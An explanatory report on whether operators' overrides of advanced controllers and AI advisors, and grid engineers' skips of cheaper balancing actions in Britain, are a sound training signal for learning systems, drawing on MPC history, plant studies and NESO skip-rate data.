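# Whether operator overrides are a reliable proxy for safe or good decisions in industrial control

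## What is an operator override, and what could it tell a learning system?

In industrial control, an operator override occurs when a human operator rejects, changes or replaces an action that an automatic system proposes, or would take unless stopped. Switching the system off also counts. The system's proposal is called a recommendation, and it is usually a new target for a temperature, flow or pressure. Refineries, chemical plants and electricity grids produce large numbers of recommendations and overrides, and their computers record many of them.

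That record appeals to people who build learning systems because refusals are easy to count. Danger is hard to measure, since the accidents that a good operator prevents never happen. A designer may therefore use refusals as a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and turn them into a reward, the number a learning system is trained to maximise. The system then learns to propose whatever operators are least likely to refuse. Whether it also learns to propose what is safe depends on why operators refuse things, and understanding their reasons requires a rough idea of how a plant works.

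### The layers of control

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a small simulated plant. A reactor makes acetone, and a distillation column separates it from the unconverted raw material. Steam heats the liquid in the reboiler, a vessel at the bottom of the column. The vapour rises through ten trays to a condenser at the top, which cools it into a liquid rich in acetone.

Eight basic control loops run this plant from minute to minute. Each loop holds one measurement at a target, the setpoint, by adjusting one flow. The loop that matters most below holds the temperature at the bottom of the column by admitting more or less steam. Once a minute it computes

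output = b + K·e + I

where e is the setpoint minus the measured temperature, K a fixed gain, b the normal output, and I a running total of past errors, so that even a small error moves the valve in the end if it persists. Nothing in the formula tests whether the setpoint is a sensible one.

An operator can choose the setpoints by hand. Many plants also have an advanced controller, most often model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the process to choose several setpoints at once within limits. Researchers are now trying language models in this role. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model proposed purity targets for a simulated column every five minutes, while the control layer beneath it stayed unchanged. Such systems can run in advisory mode, where a person must carry out or approve each recommendation,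 or in closed loop, where the system acts unless a person stops it.

The simulated acetone plant has a separate safety system of eleven interlocks. Each monitors one quantity and forces a fixed response when that quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the column normally runs at 1.0 bar, and at 1.35 bar an interlock cuts off the feed, the reactor heating and the steam, opens the cooling water fully, and stops the plant. Interlocks use the true state of the simulated process rather than the readings that the loops use, so a faulty gauge can make the loops respond wrongly without affecting the interlocks. Interlock commands also take priority over those of the operator and any advisor, though a broken valve may not respond to them.

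The advisor and the trip leave the operator a good deal of room for judgement. An operator may ask for any column-bottom temperature from 345 to 365 kelvin, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that staying within such a range does not guarantee that the plant stays within safe limits. Alarms give warning before a trip, and the operator decides how to respond.

### Advisors in 2026

Companies already sell systems that advise operators, and at least one such system has acted on a live petrochemical plant. Most of what is known about their performance comes from the sellers. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant that Honeywell, a large maker of control systems, released in April. According to the article, the assistant predicted alarms an average of five to ten minutes ahead in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies.

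The closed-loop case is a proof of concept at the Ruwais site of Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi. Writing for Honeywell, Ford (2026) reports in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an AI agent there found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, gives efficiency gains of up to 20 percent as a potential indicated by the trial, not a measured result. Honeywell introduced the platform in June, and it both makes recommendations and takes automated decisions, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge* (2026). Another Honeywell product went into the Dangote refinery in Nigeria in October. Trend's *Honeywell AI Platform targets $60M in annual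 benefits at Dangote Refinery* reports that the company estimates the product's gross benefits at more than $60 million a year, based on preliminary data.

IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI* is restrained for an article sponsored by an AI vendor. It places most industrial AI at the observing stage, with first steps into recommending actions. It also notes that advanced process control, which includes MPC, took almost thirty years to become a trusted closed-loop technology, and that most operators at first overrode its advice.

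Vendors now propose to increase automation deliberately, in steps. POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes* cites Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, who would start AI in an advisory role, with engineers and operators reviewing its recommendations, and then close one control loop at a time. Under such a plan, a long run of acceptances becomes an argument for giving the system more authority, so what a refusal means matters in practice well before anyone uses refusals as training data.

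### What operators do and what the log keeps

Suppose a distillation column is separating its products more sharply than the specification requires, so some of the steam looks wasted. An advisor suggests using less steam by lowering the temperature setpoint at the bottom of the column. An operator who disagrees can respond in several ways. Plants log these responses differently, but the records look roughly like this.

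| Form | What the operator does | Typical trace in the log | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Presses "reject" | Time, proposed value, refusal | The reason |
| Edit | Enters a cut half as large | Proposed value, entered value, the gap between them | Whether the gap is a correction or a compromise |
| Ignore | Does nothing until the proposal lapses | An expiry, or no entry at all | Whether anyone read it |
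| Clamp a limit | Sets a minimum steam flow that the controller must respect | A new limit, with no link to any one recommendation | Which later proposals the limit has prevented |
| Switch to manual | Takes the loop or the whole controller out of automatic | A change of mode and its duration | Which move the operator objected to |

Ignoring and clamping are harder for a learning system to learn from than other kinds of override. An ignored proposal may leave no record, and a clamp blocks a whole class of proposals in advance, so the log afterwards looks as if the operator agreed with the system.

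Two laboratory studies on a simulated formaldehyde plant show how researchers read such traces. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) had 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with equipment failures, and measured reaction time as the time until a participant switched a valve from automatic to manual. In one scenario the automatic pressure control had failed, so switching it off was the correct response. The paper also notes that real plants log manual interventions in audit trails that hardly anyone analyses, and that one gas company's recording method made it hard to learn anything about behaviour from them.

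In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 47 participants a suggestion box with an exact value for the controller. Participants who agreed with a suggestion pressed a button to acknowledge it and then made the change by hand. The researchers logged the acknowledgements and the gap between the suggested value and the value the participant chose. They assumed the suggestion was optimal, so they counted a larger gap as a larger human error, and they report that larger gaps went with worse consequences. This result gives the assumption some support for faults the experimenters designed themselves, but much less for a plant where the advisor may be wrong. A designer who trains a system on overrides makes the opposite assumption and treats the gap as the machine's error, but the gap alone does not show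 whether the operator or the machine was mistaken.

### Other things called overrides

A search of a plant's records for the word "override" will turn up much that has nothing to do with operators disagreeing, because control engineers use "override control" to mean an automatic selector. In Wade's textbook definition, from *Override (Selector) Control*, one process variable controls in normal operation and another takes over in abnormal operation to keep the process from exceeding a limit.

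Control Global's *Controlling two variables with one valve* describes an example close to the steam case. Several pieces of equipment draw steam from a common pipe, the header. Two controllers each compute an opening for the reboiler's steam valve, one to meet the column's demand for steam and the other to maintain header pressure. A selector passes the lower of the two to the valve. If header pressure falls, the column gets less steam regardless of how much it needs. This happens without any human judgment, and a selector of this kind also returns control without operator action once the abnormal condition has passed.

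Bypassing a safety trip disables an interlock, for instance while a technician tests it. A wrong bypass removes the plant's last automatic protection, whereas refusing an advisor's proposal leaves that protection in place.

### One refusal, five reasons

In the column example, the advisor proposes 353 kelvin instead of 355, the operator presses "reject", and the log records the time, the two values and the rejection. Any of the following could explain the rejection.

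- A colleague has just reported by radio that the pump at the bottom of the column is leaking. With less steam less liquid boils off, and more of it has to leave through that pump.
- The thermometer reads too high. The column is already cooler than the advisor's data suggest, and the operator has noticed that the neighbouring readings do not fit.
- Last winter a similar cut spoiled a night's production. Engineers have since replaced the valve that caused it.
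- Alarms are coming in from another unit. A column left alone needs no watching for the next hour.
- "We never run it that way."

Only the refusal over the leak means that the operator judged cutting steam to be dangerous, and even then the log is misleading because no instrument recorded the leak. A learning system given an ordinary afternoon's temperatures and flows, with a refusal attached, may learn that cutting steam on ordinary afternoons is dangerous. The refusal over the thermometer is also correct, but it is the thermometer that needs repair. Ford, writing from the vendor's side, concedes that a recommendation based on isolated data can be technically correct and still inappropriate for the actual conditions. The memory of last winter was once good evidence but is now out of date. A refusal during the busy hour reflects the operator's workload. A refusal out of habit may have a sound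 reason that everyone has forgotten, or no reason at all.

### Safe decisions and good decisions

Even when the reason for a refusal is known, whether it was safe and whether it was good need to be judged separately. A safe decision keeps the risk of harm acceptably low; a good one does well on cost, quality, output and wear. These judgements can differ in the formaldehyde plant, where the absorber, the vessel in which water takes up the product, can overheat. Amazu and colleagues note that adding water to cool it may lose some of the product. An advisor might recommend leaving the water unchanged, and the operator might add more. If the absorber really was close to overheating, the override was right for safety, but scoring the shift by tonnes produced would count it as a mistake because it reduced output.

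The safety system makes the same trade more crudely, since a trip protects people by stopping production. When nobody intervened in the simulated acetone plant, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, and Vyas and Mercangöz estimated the loss at $399,000 using assumed prices. A stop also doesn't show that the last human decision was poor. In four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, no single action they evaluated would have prevented the stop. An operator who refused a recommendation in those scenarios would have done no worse than one who accepted it.

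### When an override would be a clean label

Call a recommendation dangerous, D, if carrying it out would put the plant at unacceptable risk, and write O for an override. Overrides label danger cleanly if they come whenever there is danger and never otherwise:

P(O | D) = 1 and P(O | not D) = 0.

For that the operator must see the danger, act only on danger, always act on it, and bear no cost for acting.

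Recognizing danger takes information and competence, and a judge who lacks them can do harm. Vyas and Mercangöz tested this with machines as judges. When the smallest of their language models proposed the actions, 13 of the 20 scenarios ended in a stop with no check on its proposals, 7 with fixed rules checking them, and 15, the worst result, with a language model checking them.

The condition that operators act only on danger matters most, because dangerous recommendations are presumably rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommendation in a hundred is dangerous, and that the operator refuses nine in ten of the dangerous ones and, for other reasons, one in ten of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator then refuses 9 dangerous ones and 99 harmless ones, so only about 8 percent of refusals mark real danger. Refusals are a poor label for danger in this case, even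 though the operator is quite good at catching it.

Operators also can't be counted on to act every time. British guidance lets plants treat an operator's response to an alarm as a safety function. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, credits the low-integrity class of such functions with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10. At least a tenth of the risk therefore remains, even when the response is planned and the alarm is specified. Noticing a dangerous recommendation without an alarm is surely harder.

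Whether operators override a proposal also depends on how much work each choice involves. They will let doubtful proposals through if each refusal requires a written justification, and they will refuse harmless ones if doing so spares them an hour of watching a column settle.

An automatic system can also block proposals for reasons other than danger, even though nerves and workload don't affect it. Rosenthal built a gate that copies the simulated column, runs the copy thirty minutes ahead under each proposal, and blocks the proposal if the copy breaks any of nine limits. In a pass of 250 simulated cases, the gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the operating specification sat exactly on one of the limits, which left even a column running normally with no margin. The nine "safety" limits also include product purity, which is usually a quality measure. Rosenthal still credits the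 gate with correcting 318 harmful proposals. It also has an advantage over the operator with the reject button, because each time it blocks a proposal it records which limit was at stake and by what margin.

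## Why do plant operators switch off or restrict advanced controllers?

AI advisors are too new to have a long record of operators refusing their advice, but model predictive control has been around for decades. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) dates the first such method to around 1980. By 2014 companies had installed close to ten thousand of these controllers, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control* (Lu, 2014), a lecture from Honeywell, which sells them. At most sites, operators make the final decision on whether the controller runs. Their decisions are the closest thing industry has to decades of override data, although most of the surviving record consists of engineers' recollections and a few averages.

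### How MPC moves a plant towards its limits

Engineers who set up an MPC sort the plant's measurements into three groups. The controller may move the manipulated variables, such as the steam to a distillation column, and must keep the controlled variables, such as product purity or the column's pressure, within limits. Disturbance variables, such as the outside air temperature, affect the plant but nobody can adjust them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, gives typical numbers for a refinery controller: 6 to 8 manipulated variables, 20 to 30 controlled ones and 2 or 3 disturbances.

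The engineers then move the plant in small steps and fit a model to each response. The model often has only three numbers: the gain (how far the controlled variable finally moves for one unit of the manipulated one), the delay before anything happens, and the time constant, which describes how quickly the change then develops. With these models the controller repeats a cycle, typically once a minute:

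1. It predicts where each controlled variable will settle if nothing moves, and corrects the prediction with the latest measurements.
2. An optimiser calculates the most profitable resting point that the limits allow.
3. A second calculation plans a series of moves towards that point, trading accuracy against abrupt movement.
4. The controller makes the first of those moves and starts again.

For the optimiser, let u be the present values of the manipulated variables, y the predicted resting values of the controlled ones, G the table of gains, and p the profit from raising each manipulated variable by one unit. The optimiser chooses the change Δu that makes p·Δu as large as possible while

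u_low ≤ u + Δu ≤ u_high and y_low ≤ y + G·Δu ≤ y_high.

Because all of these relations are linear, a best point lies at a corner of the permitted region, where several limits meet. An MPC that is working well therefore runs the plant against its limits for most of the day. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant on advanced control, compares it to cruise control, which holds a car's speed so steady that the driver can set it to 69 miles an hour on a 70-mile-an-hour road. The comparison describes the controller at its best.

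### Why a correct move can look wrong

Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine. The paper passes through heated dryer sections, and instruments measure its moisture at the size press and then at the reel. Steam in dryer section four mainly controls the moisture at the press, and steam in section five mainly controls the moisture at the reel. A disturbance then pushes both readings off target.

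With two separate loops, the first brings the press moisture back to target, but the second raises its steam to the maximum and the reel moisture still stays too high. An MPC handles the same disturbance by adding extra steam in section four. The paper then leaves the press drier than the press target, so it reaches the reel closer to the reel target.

Some made-up numbers show why the controller does this. Suppose the separate loops leave the press exactly on target and the reel 1 point too wet, and that drying the paper by x points at the press dries it by 0.5x at the reel. If the controller minimises the sum of the squared errors,

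x² + (1 − 0.5x)²,

the best choice is x = 0.4. The press ends 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 too wet, and the sum falls from 1 to 0.8.

The controller's use of steam moves a reading that was fine off target, and Forbes and colleagues expect many operators who see this to think the controller has overreacted. Basic loops rarely puzzle operators in this way. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) attributes these loops' wide acceptance to clear cause and effect.

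An operator who switches the MPC off at this point averts no danger and, by the controller's measure, makes the paper worse. But that measure gives both errors equal weight. If overdry paper causes trouble at the press that the engineers never heard about, their weights are wrong and the operator has some justification. The length of the override doesn't show which case applies, because an operator puzzled by one move may leave the controller off for the rest of the shift, as Forbes and colleagues warn.

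### Service factors and clamped limits

Plants often summarise their use of an MPC by its service factor, the share of time the controller is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites averages of 86 percent from a Shell survey and 77 percent from a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. At those averages, a controller would be off for about 51 and 84 days a year, respectively. The article is undated, but its mention of two decades of MPC applications suggests the early 2000s.

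A more recent industry-wide average is hard to find, possibly because, as Forbes and colleagues note, the industry has no standard way of monitoring these controllers. In a 2013 lecture, the Norwegian oil company Statoil described a service factor of at least 99 percent as normal after a project, but that was an aim, not a survey result.

The averages are also a poor guide to how often operators object. Engineers cause some of the lost time by switching controllers off for repairs and tests, so counting all of it as operator objections would overstate them. A larger error is to miss the objections of operators who disable a controller almost completely without switching it off.

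Operators can leave an advanced controller on but restrict it by moving its upper and lower limits closer together. Suppose a model predictive controller may set a column's steam flow anywhere from 8 to 12 tonnes an hour, and each extra tonne an hour warms the bottom of the column by 2 kelvin. The controller can then shift the temperature over a range of 8 kelvin. If an operator resets the limits to 9.9 and 10.1 tonnes an hour, the range shrinks to 0.4 kelvin. The controller still runs its calculation every minute and has a service factor of 100 percent, but in effect the operator has gone back to choosing the steam flow by hand.

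Boder investigated an optimiser that had been off for some time at a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into petrol and other light products. The operators had begun overriding it long before it was switched off, gradually clamping most of the flows, temperatures and pressures in the controllers beneath it, along with many of the product and equipment limits, until it had nothing left to adjust. Boder calls such clamping the most common problem he has seen with these controllers.

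The Oil & Gas Journal article claims that 25 percent of MPC applications fail within months and another 40 percent within about three years, which is hard to reconcile with average uptimes of 77 and 86 percent. Clamping may also explain this discrepancy, since many of the failed controllers may have stayed on but been clamped too tightly to act. The surveyed companies may also have maintained their controllers unusually well, or the failure figures may be too pessimistic, since the article's second part presents software for diagnosing faulty controllers.

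Most plants let operators change the controller's limits freely. A few prevent clamping by locking most of the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Boder sees an advantage in this, because when a controller is plainly off, engineers have to deal with the cause. He concedes that locking also gives good operators less scope to manage the limits.

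### Faults in the controller

Boder writes as an engineer frustrated by operators who switch off his controllers, but most of the reasons he lists are faults in the controller. Oil & Gas Journal describes many of the same reasons. Neither source rates the resulting overrides, so the last two columns of the table are inferences.

| Fault | What happens | Was the override justified? | What it suggests about safety |
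|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated model | A fouled heat exchanger or a new feed rate changes the plant's response, and the controller moves too much or too little | Usually | Depends on which limit is near; often only quality suffers |
| Bad analyser or estimate | The controller corrects a purity that was never off target | Yes, until someone repairs it | The instrument is at fault, and the same move may be safe with a true reading |
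| Missing limit | The controller ignores something that operators watch | Yes, if the limit is real | Possibly a hazard that nobody put in the model |
| Outdated aim | The site now wants low costs, but the controller still pursues maximum output | Yes, on business grounds | Very little |
| Conditions outside the design | Equipment fails or the unit is shutting down | Usually | The plant may be in danger, whatever the controller's last move was |

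Overrides are most useful to learn from when the operator knows of a limit that the controller's model leaves out. The limit may have been missing from the start, or a later change in the plant may have created it.

Operators may not know which fault they are facing. A large MPC contains hundreds of models, and Oil & Gas Journal says that finding the cause of a problem can take an engineer days or weeks. An operator whose column is drifting has only minutes, so switching the controller off is reasonable even if the suspected model later turns out to be sound.

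Boder finds that operators faced with one problem tend to switch off the whole controller rather than just the part causing it, and that this affects large controllers most. An objection to one steam flow can therefore take six or seven unrelated variables out of service. Removing only the problem variable can also cause trouble, because the controller recalculates with the remaining variables and, according to Forbes and colleagues, may move some of them in unexpected ways.

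### When the plant leaves normal conditions

Equipment failures and other upsets give the clearest safety reason for an override. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) draws on visits to more than five refineries and more than a week of formal observation. It reports that crews typically turn advanced control off in an abnormal situation and work from general procedures. By the time the operator takes over, the controller has pushed the plant into a corner of its operating range, close to what the paper calls a cliff, and conditions can deteriorate quickly when one of the controller's assumptions fails.

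Operators make these overrides in response to danger, and they are mostly right to do so. They are objecting to the use of the controller in conditions it was not designed for, though its latest action may have been harmless.

One case involving a basic control loop shows how misleading the record of even a well-judged override can be. In a catalytic cracker, hot catalyst meets the oil in a vertical pipe called the riser. Another vessel then burns carbon off the used catalyst with air. If the riser cools, a loop opens a valve to admit more hot catalyst, which normally warms it. In this case, a blower failed and the unit lost half its combustion air. The riser cooled as a result, and the loop's usual response would have been wrong, because adding catalyst with half the air lowers the temperature further.

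The written procedure told the operator to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint, so the loop detected no temperature shortfall and added no catalyst. The operator was right to override the loop, but no one wanted the riser to run at that temperature. Software that treated the setpoint as the operator's preferred temperature would learn to run the unit too cold.

### Displays and training

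Some operators switch off a working controller because they can't tell that it is working. In 2000, Guerlain and Jamieson studied how refinery operators interact with model predictive control (MPC). Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs of Field and Control Room Operators*, draw on that work to argue that plant operators have to manage automation more often, and in more intricate ways, than pilots do with a flight management system. They also argue that MPC demands a deeper understanding of the process, even though it may seem to relieve operators of routine work, because operators are still responsible for what it does.

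In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis to work out what operators need to notice, remember and decide in their job. They found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor the controller, diagnose its problems or adjust it.

The MIT slides reproduce two of these pages. One covers a single temperature and lists its current value of 579.3 and its limits of 400 and 600 among scaling factors, error weights and other settings. The other is a grid of gains linking fifteen controlled variables to ten manipulated ones. To find out why a valve had just opened, an operator might have to compare several such pages while conditions in the plant kept changing.

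The redesign replaced much of this with small graphics. For each variable, they showed the present value against two sets of limits, the operator's own and the engineers' outer ones. They also showed when a value was close to or beyond its limit, when a valve couldn't open or close any further, and which direction the optimiser was pushing. Operators could see trends as graphs and try out a change before making it. Guerlain and colleagues conclude that better design can make such a controller less complex to work with and easier to understand. Their paper is a design case study, so it supports that conclusion better than it would a claim about how many overrides a new display prevents.

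*Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2023) still describes the industry's display tools as awkward, static tables.

Training has similar gaps. Many control-room operators learn the plant during years of outdoor work on the equipment. Kluge and colleagues point out that their understanding therefore depends partly on which upsets they happened to experience. Boder has met operators who came back from a long break to a controller they had never seen, and he thinks it quite reasonable for them to switch it off. An operator who can't predict a controller can't tell its odd but correct moves from its faults, so switching it off is defensible but isn't evidence that anything was wrong.

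Forbes and colleagues report that at Saudi Aramco, which runs more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, controller use is clearly better where operators attend basic training and talk regularly with engineers. This is based on the experience of co-authors who work there. Sites that train well may also maintain their controllers well, so training may not explain the whole difference.

### Operators' preferences and the engineers' account of them

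Boder has also seen operators switch off a sound controller because they liked running the unit themselves. Plant records can't show how common this is, and experiments on trust and self-confidence are better suited to studying it. When the plant is running smoothly, such an override probably costs some money and implies no danger. It may also give operators manual practice they will need in the next upset, a benefit Boder doesn't consider. Hebert (2012), in *Under the Hood with MPC*, quotes Richard McCormick, who installs such systems, as saying that operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move things by hand.

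Manual control has its own hazards. Krebsbach and Musliner describe how an operator can type 99 instead of 9 and open a valve almost fully, causing a disturbance that lasts for hours. They also saw operators repeatedly depart from written procedures. When a procedure calls for closing a valve gradually over half an hour, an operator might close it in two large steps a few minutes apart, upset the plant, and never realize that the steps caused the upset. A trainer who recorded such mistakes told the researchers that he would not discuss them with the operators, to avoid offending them. Without this feedback, operators have little chance to learn which of their interventions did harm.

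Operators have a better case for keeping a plant away from its limits. McCormick calls the distance a "safety cushion" and counts its removal among the benefits of MPC. Control engineers see the cushion as lost profit, but it also gives operators time to respond to a fault. The acetone column described earlier normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35. If a cooling fault raised the pressure by 0.05 bar a minute, an operator would have seven minutes before the trip when starting from 1.0 bar, but only three when starting from 1.2 bar. Clamping a limit to keep those four minutes can be a sensible safety decision, even though every move it blocks would have stayed within the permitted range. Whether it is worth the lost production depends on how often such faults occur and how quickly the crew can respond.

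Hardly any of this history comes from operators themselves. Boder sells advanced control, and so does Honeywell, the employer of both Forbes and Musliner. Krebsbach and Musliner also argue for a kind of intelligent assistant that they helped to develop. Writers in this position can easily blame poor training for problems that an operator would blame on the controller. Kluge and colleagues, for instance, cite an estimate that as many as 60 percent of automatic control loops underperform, and blame operators for not understanding the loops well enough. Oil & Gas Journal reports that 40 to 80 percent of basic loops could perform much better, but attributes this mainly to valves, sensors, tuning and design.

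Although Perry is a control engineer at Chevron Phillips Chemical, her paper *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* (2019) takes the operators' side. She treats operators as customers and low use of a controller as a sign that they don't find it useful. Boder asks for the discipline to resist clamping, but Perry says that operators who clamp a limit to prevent poor control have usually run into a design fault, or a wrong or missing model. The two may have seen different plants, or they may be describing different stages of the same sequence, in which an operator clamps a limit for a good reason and nobody releases it after the fault is gone. Boder's catalytic cracker would fit either reading, since he reports that the limits tightened gradually but not what each operator was trying to prevent.

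## What explains grid engineers' departures from the cheapest option?

Process plants keep sparse records of why their operators override a controller. Better records are available for Britain's electricity grid, where the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand. NESO publishes how often its control room chooses a more expensive action over a cheaper one, and in July 2026 it also released a study of the causes.

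NESO calls a departure from the cheapest option a skip. It is measured against a price ranking that software works out afterwards, so the engineer may not have rejected any recommendation. Dispatch software does advise engineers during their shift, but its advice can differ from the later ranking, so an engineer may cause a skip by following the advice or avoid one by rejecting it for something cheaper.

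### How NESO counts skips

Power stations, batteries and other suppliers sell flexibility to NESO in the Balancing Mechanism, a market that runs close to real time. They submit offers, which are prices for supplying more electricity, and bids, which are prices for supplying less. The control room accepts a bid or an offer by sending an instruction. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026.

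NESO's *Skip Rate Methodology & Implementation guide* (2024) sets out the calculation, which runs on the previous day's data. It covers each five-minute period and treats bids and offers separately. For offers the steps are:

1. Add up the energy that the control room accepted.
2. List every feasible offer, accepted or not, from cheapest to dearest. This is the merit order.
3. Count from the cheap end until the list covers the total from step 1.
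4. Mark as skipped any energy in that cheap portion that the control room did not accept.

The skip rate is the skipped energy divided by the total from step 1. The hardest part is deciding which options were feasible. A wind farm can't supply more power than the wind allows, and a cold power station may need hours of notice, so NESO removes such options in stages. The totals in NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), slides from a January meeting with companies in the market, show how much these exclusions matter.

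| Stage | What NESO removes | Accepted (thousand GWh) | Skipped (thousand GWh) | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 22.6 | 14.5 | 64% |
| 1 | Offers from wind farms | 22.6 | 12.2 | 54% |
| 2 | Units needing very long notice; energy affected by network limits | 12.3 | 6.6 | 54% |
| 3 | Other actions taken for the sake of the network | 8.9 | 4.3 | 48% |
| 4 | Reversals of earlier instructions | 8.9 | 4.2 | 47% |
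| 5 | Units needing more than half an hour's notice; pumped storage that would have to switch direction | 5.0 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 6 | Energy tied to mandatory frequency response | 3.8 | 1.4 | 37% |

The percentages are calculated from the rounded volumes. The rate falls from 64 to 37 percent across the rows, although the engineers' decisions are the same in each. By stage 6, NESO has excluded more than four-fifths of the accepted energy, much of it because engineers accepted it to protect the network. NESO calculates its headline rate at stage 5.

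### The same decisions at 40 and 25 percent

NESO illustrates the last exclusion with eleven 1 MWh blocks of energy, numbered from cheapest (1) to most expensive (11). The control room needs 5 MWh and accepts blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The five cheapest are blocks 1 to 5, so it has skipped blocks 3 and 4, and the skip rate is 2/5, or 40 percent.

Some generators, however, provide mandatory frequency response: they automatically raise or lower their output when the grid's frequency drifts from 50 hertz. A unit can do this only if its output has room to change, so engineers may leave a cheap unit alone to preserve that room or accept a more expensive one to create it. In the example, block 3 belongs to a unit that is already providing the response, and the control room accepted either block 6 or block 9 to prepare another unit for it (the result is the same either way). Excluding block 3 and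 the block accepted for frequency response leaves four accepted blocks. The four cheapest blocks are now 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the control room skipped only block 4, so the rate is 1/4, or 25 percent.

Engineers were already using block 3 for something else, but a dispatch system trained on the first version would have learned that they disliked the unit. LCP Delta, the consultancy that designed the original method for NESO, had listed the missing exclusion as a limitation, and NESO added the exclusion in 2025.

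The calculation is also distorted because it treats a unit's spare output as available at once. Many units need time to ramp up or down, so even the cheapest plan can contain skips. Suppose a unit charges £80 per MWh in one half-hour and £120 in the half-hours on either side, while other units charge £100 throughout. To deliver 40 MWh in the cheap half-hour, it must also deliver 5 MWh while ramping up and 5 MWh while ramping down. Using it saves £800 in the cheap half-hour and costs £200 extra during ramping, for a net saving of £600, but the 10 MWh delivered while ramping still count as accepted out of merit order.

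NESO estimates that the lowest achievable skip rate is at least 21 percent on the stage 5 measure. It calls the estimate indicative because the analysis was simple and the data were limited. If the estimate is roughly right, no engineer could have avoided about half of the skips in an average month of 2025.

### The trend since January 2025

Dyke reports that the skip rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* reports that the average rate for batteries fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026. For pumped storage, which pumps water uphill and generates electricity when it flows back down, the rate fell from 59 to 49 percent over the same period.

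Better tools probably explain part of the fall. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* credits its new dispatch software, the Open Balancing Platform, and tools that track the skip rate in near real time and suggest which units to instruct to keep it low. Those tools also make the rate less useful as a record of independent judgement, because engineers who see it during a shift may try to keep it low even when they would otherwise have held a unit back.

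The improvement then partly reversed. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the combined rate for bids and offers was 31 percent in April, 30 in May, 35 in June and 39 in July. The average from January to June was 31 percent, just above NESO's target of 30. The rate for batteries was about 44 percent in both July 2025 and July 2026, although the battery energy that belonged in the cheapest set rose from 138 to 374 GWh.

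NESO links the summer increase to low or negative prices, changing conditions and the limits of particular technologies. In some cases, engineers may have committed slower plants early to be sure of having enough power, and kept batteries free for later. When conditions changed, the batteries appeared to have been skipped. If so, these skips resulted from cautious decisions made hours earlier, and little can be learned about the engineers' concerns from the five-minute periods in which the skips appear.

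The offer skip rate can also rise while engineers skip less energy. Between June and July 2026, skipped offers fell from 101 to 85 GWh, but the energy needed from offers fell faster, from 297 to 226 GWh, so the rate rose from 34 to 38 percent.

### What skips cost

LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) checked NESO's estimate of the cost of skips. The calculation compares what NESO paid for the actions it took with what the cheapest set would have cost in the same five minutes. If the block numbers in the earlier example were prices in pounds, the accepted blocks would cost £23 and the five cheapest £15, so the skips would cost £8.

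Using stage 6, the total for January to September 2025 was £26.56 million, or about £2.95 million a month. NESO's figure for the whole year is £2.9 million a month, which it says is 3.5 percent of the cost of energy balancing in the market. More than a third of the energy was out of merit order, so for the total to be this low, the typical skipped option can't have been much cheaper than its replacement.

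LCP Delta considers the estimate too high for the actions it covers, for these reasons:

- It treats each five-minute period on its own. A battery can't discharge in every period in which it was cheap, because it runs out.
- It ignores how full each battery was at the time.
- It assumes that engineers knew in advance exactly how much energy they would need.

NESO tested the first problem by limiting how often batteries could charge and discharge. A limit of three cycles a day changed the estimated cost very little, but a limit of one cycle cut it by about a quarter.

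The estimate understates the total for all balancing because it leaves out actions taken to manage the network. LCP Delta rates this omission as highly material and recommends that NESO analyse it. LCP Delta reproduced NESO's figures exactly, but it took the underlying prices, volumes and classifications as given.

Neither NESO nor LCP Delta puts a value on the security that a skip may have provided. The calculation treats a battery kept full for an emergency that never came as wasted money, just like a battery that an engineer forgot. The £2.95 million is therefore the most that better choices could have saved, but it doesn't show whether the choices were poor.

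### What the root-cause analysis found

NESO's root-cause analysis (RCA) began with workshops and a first look at the data, which produced 38 hypotheses. *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports on the 25 that NESO investigated. The analysts used more than 25 datasets and over 70 variables, or more than 420 counting the same variables at earlier times.

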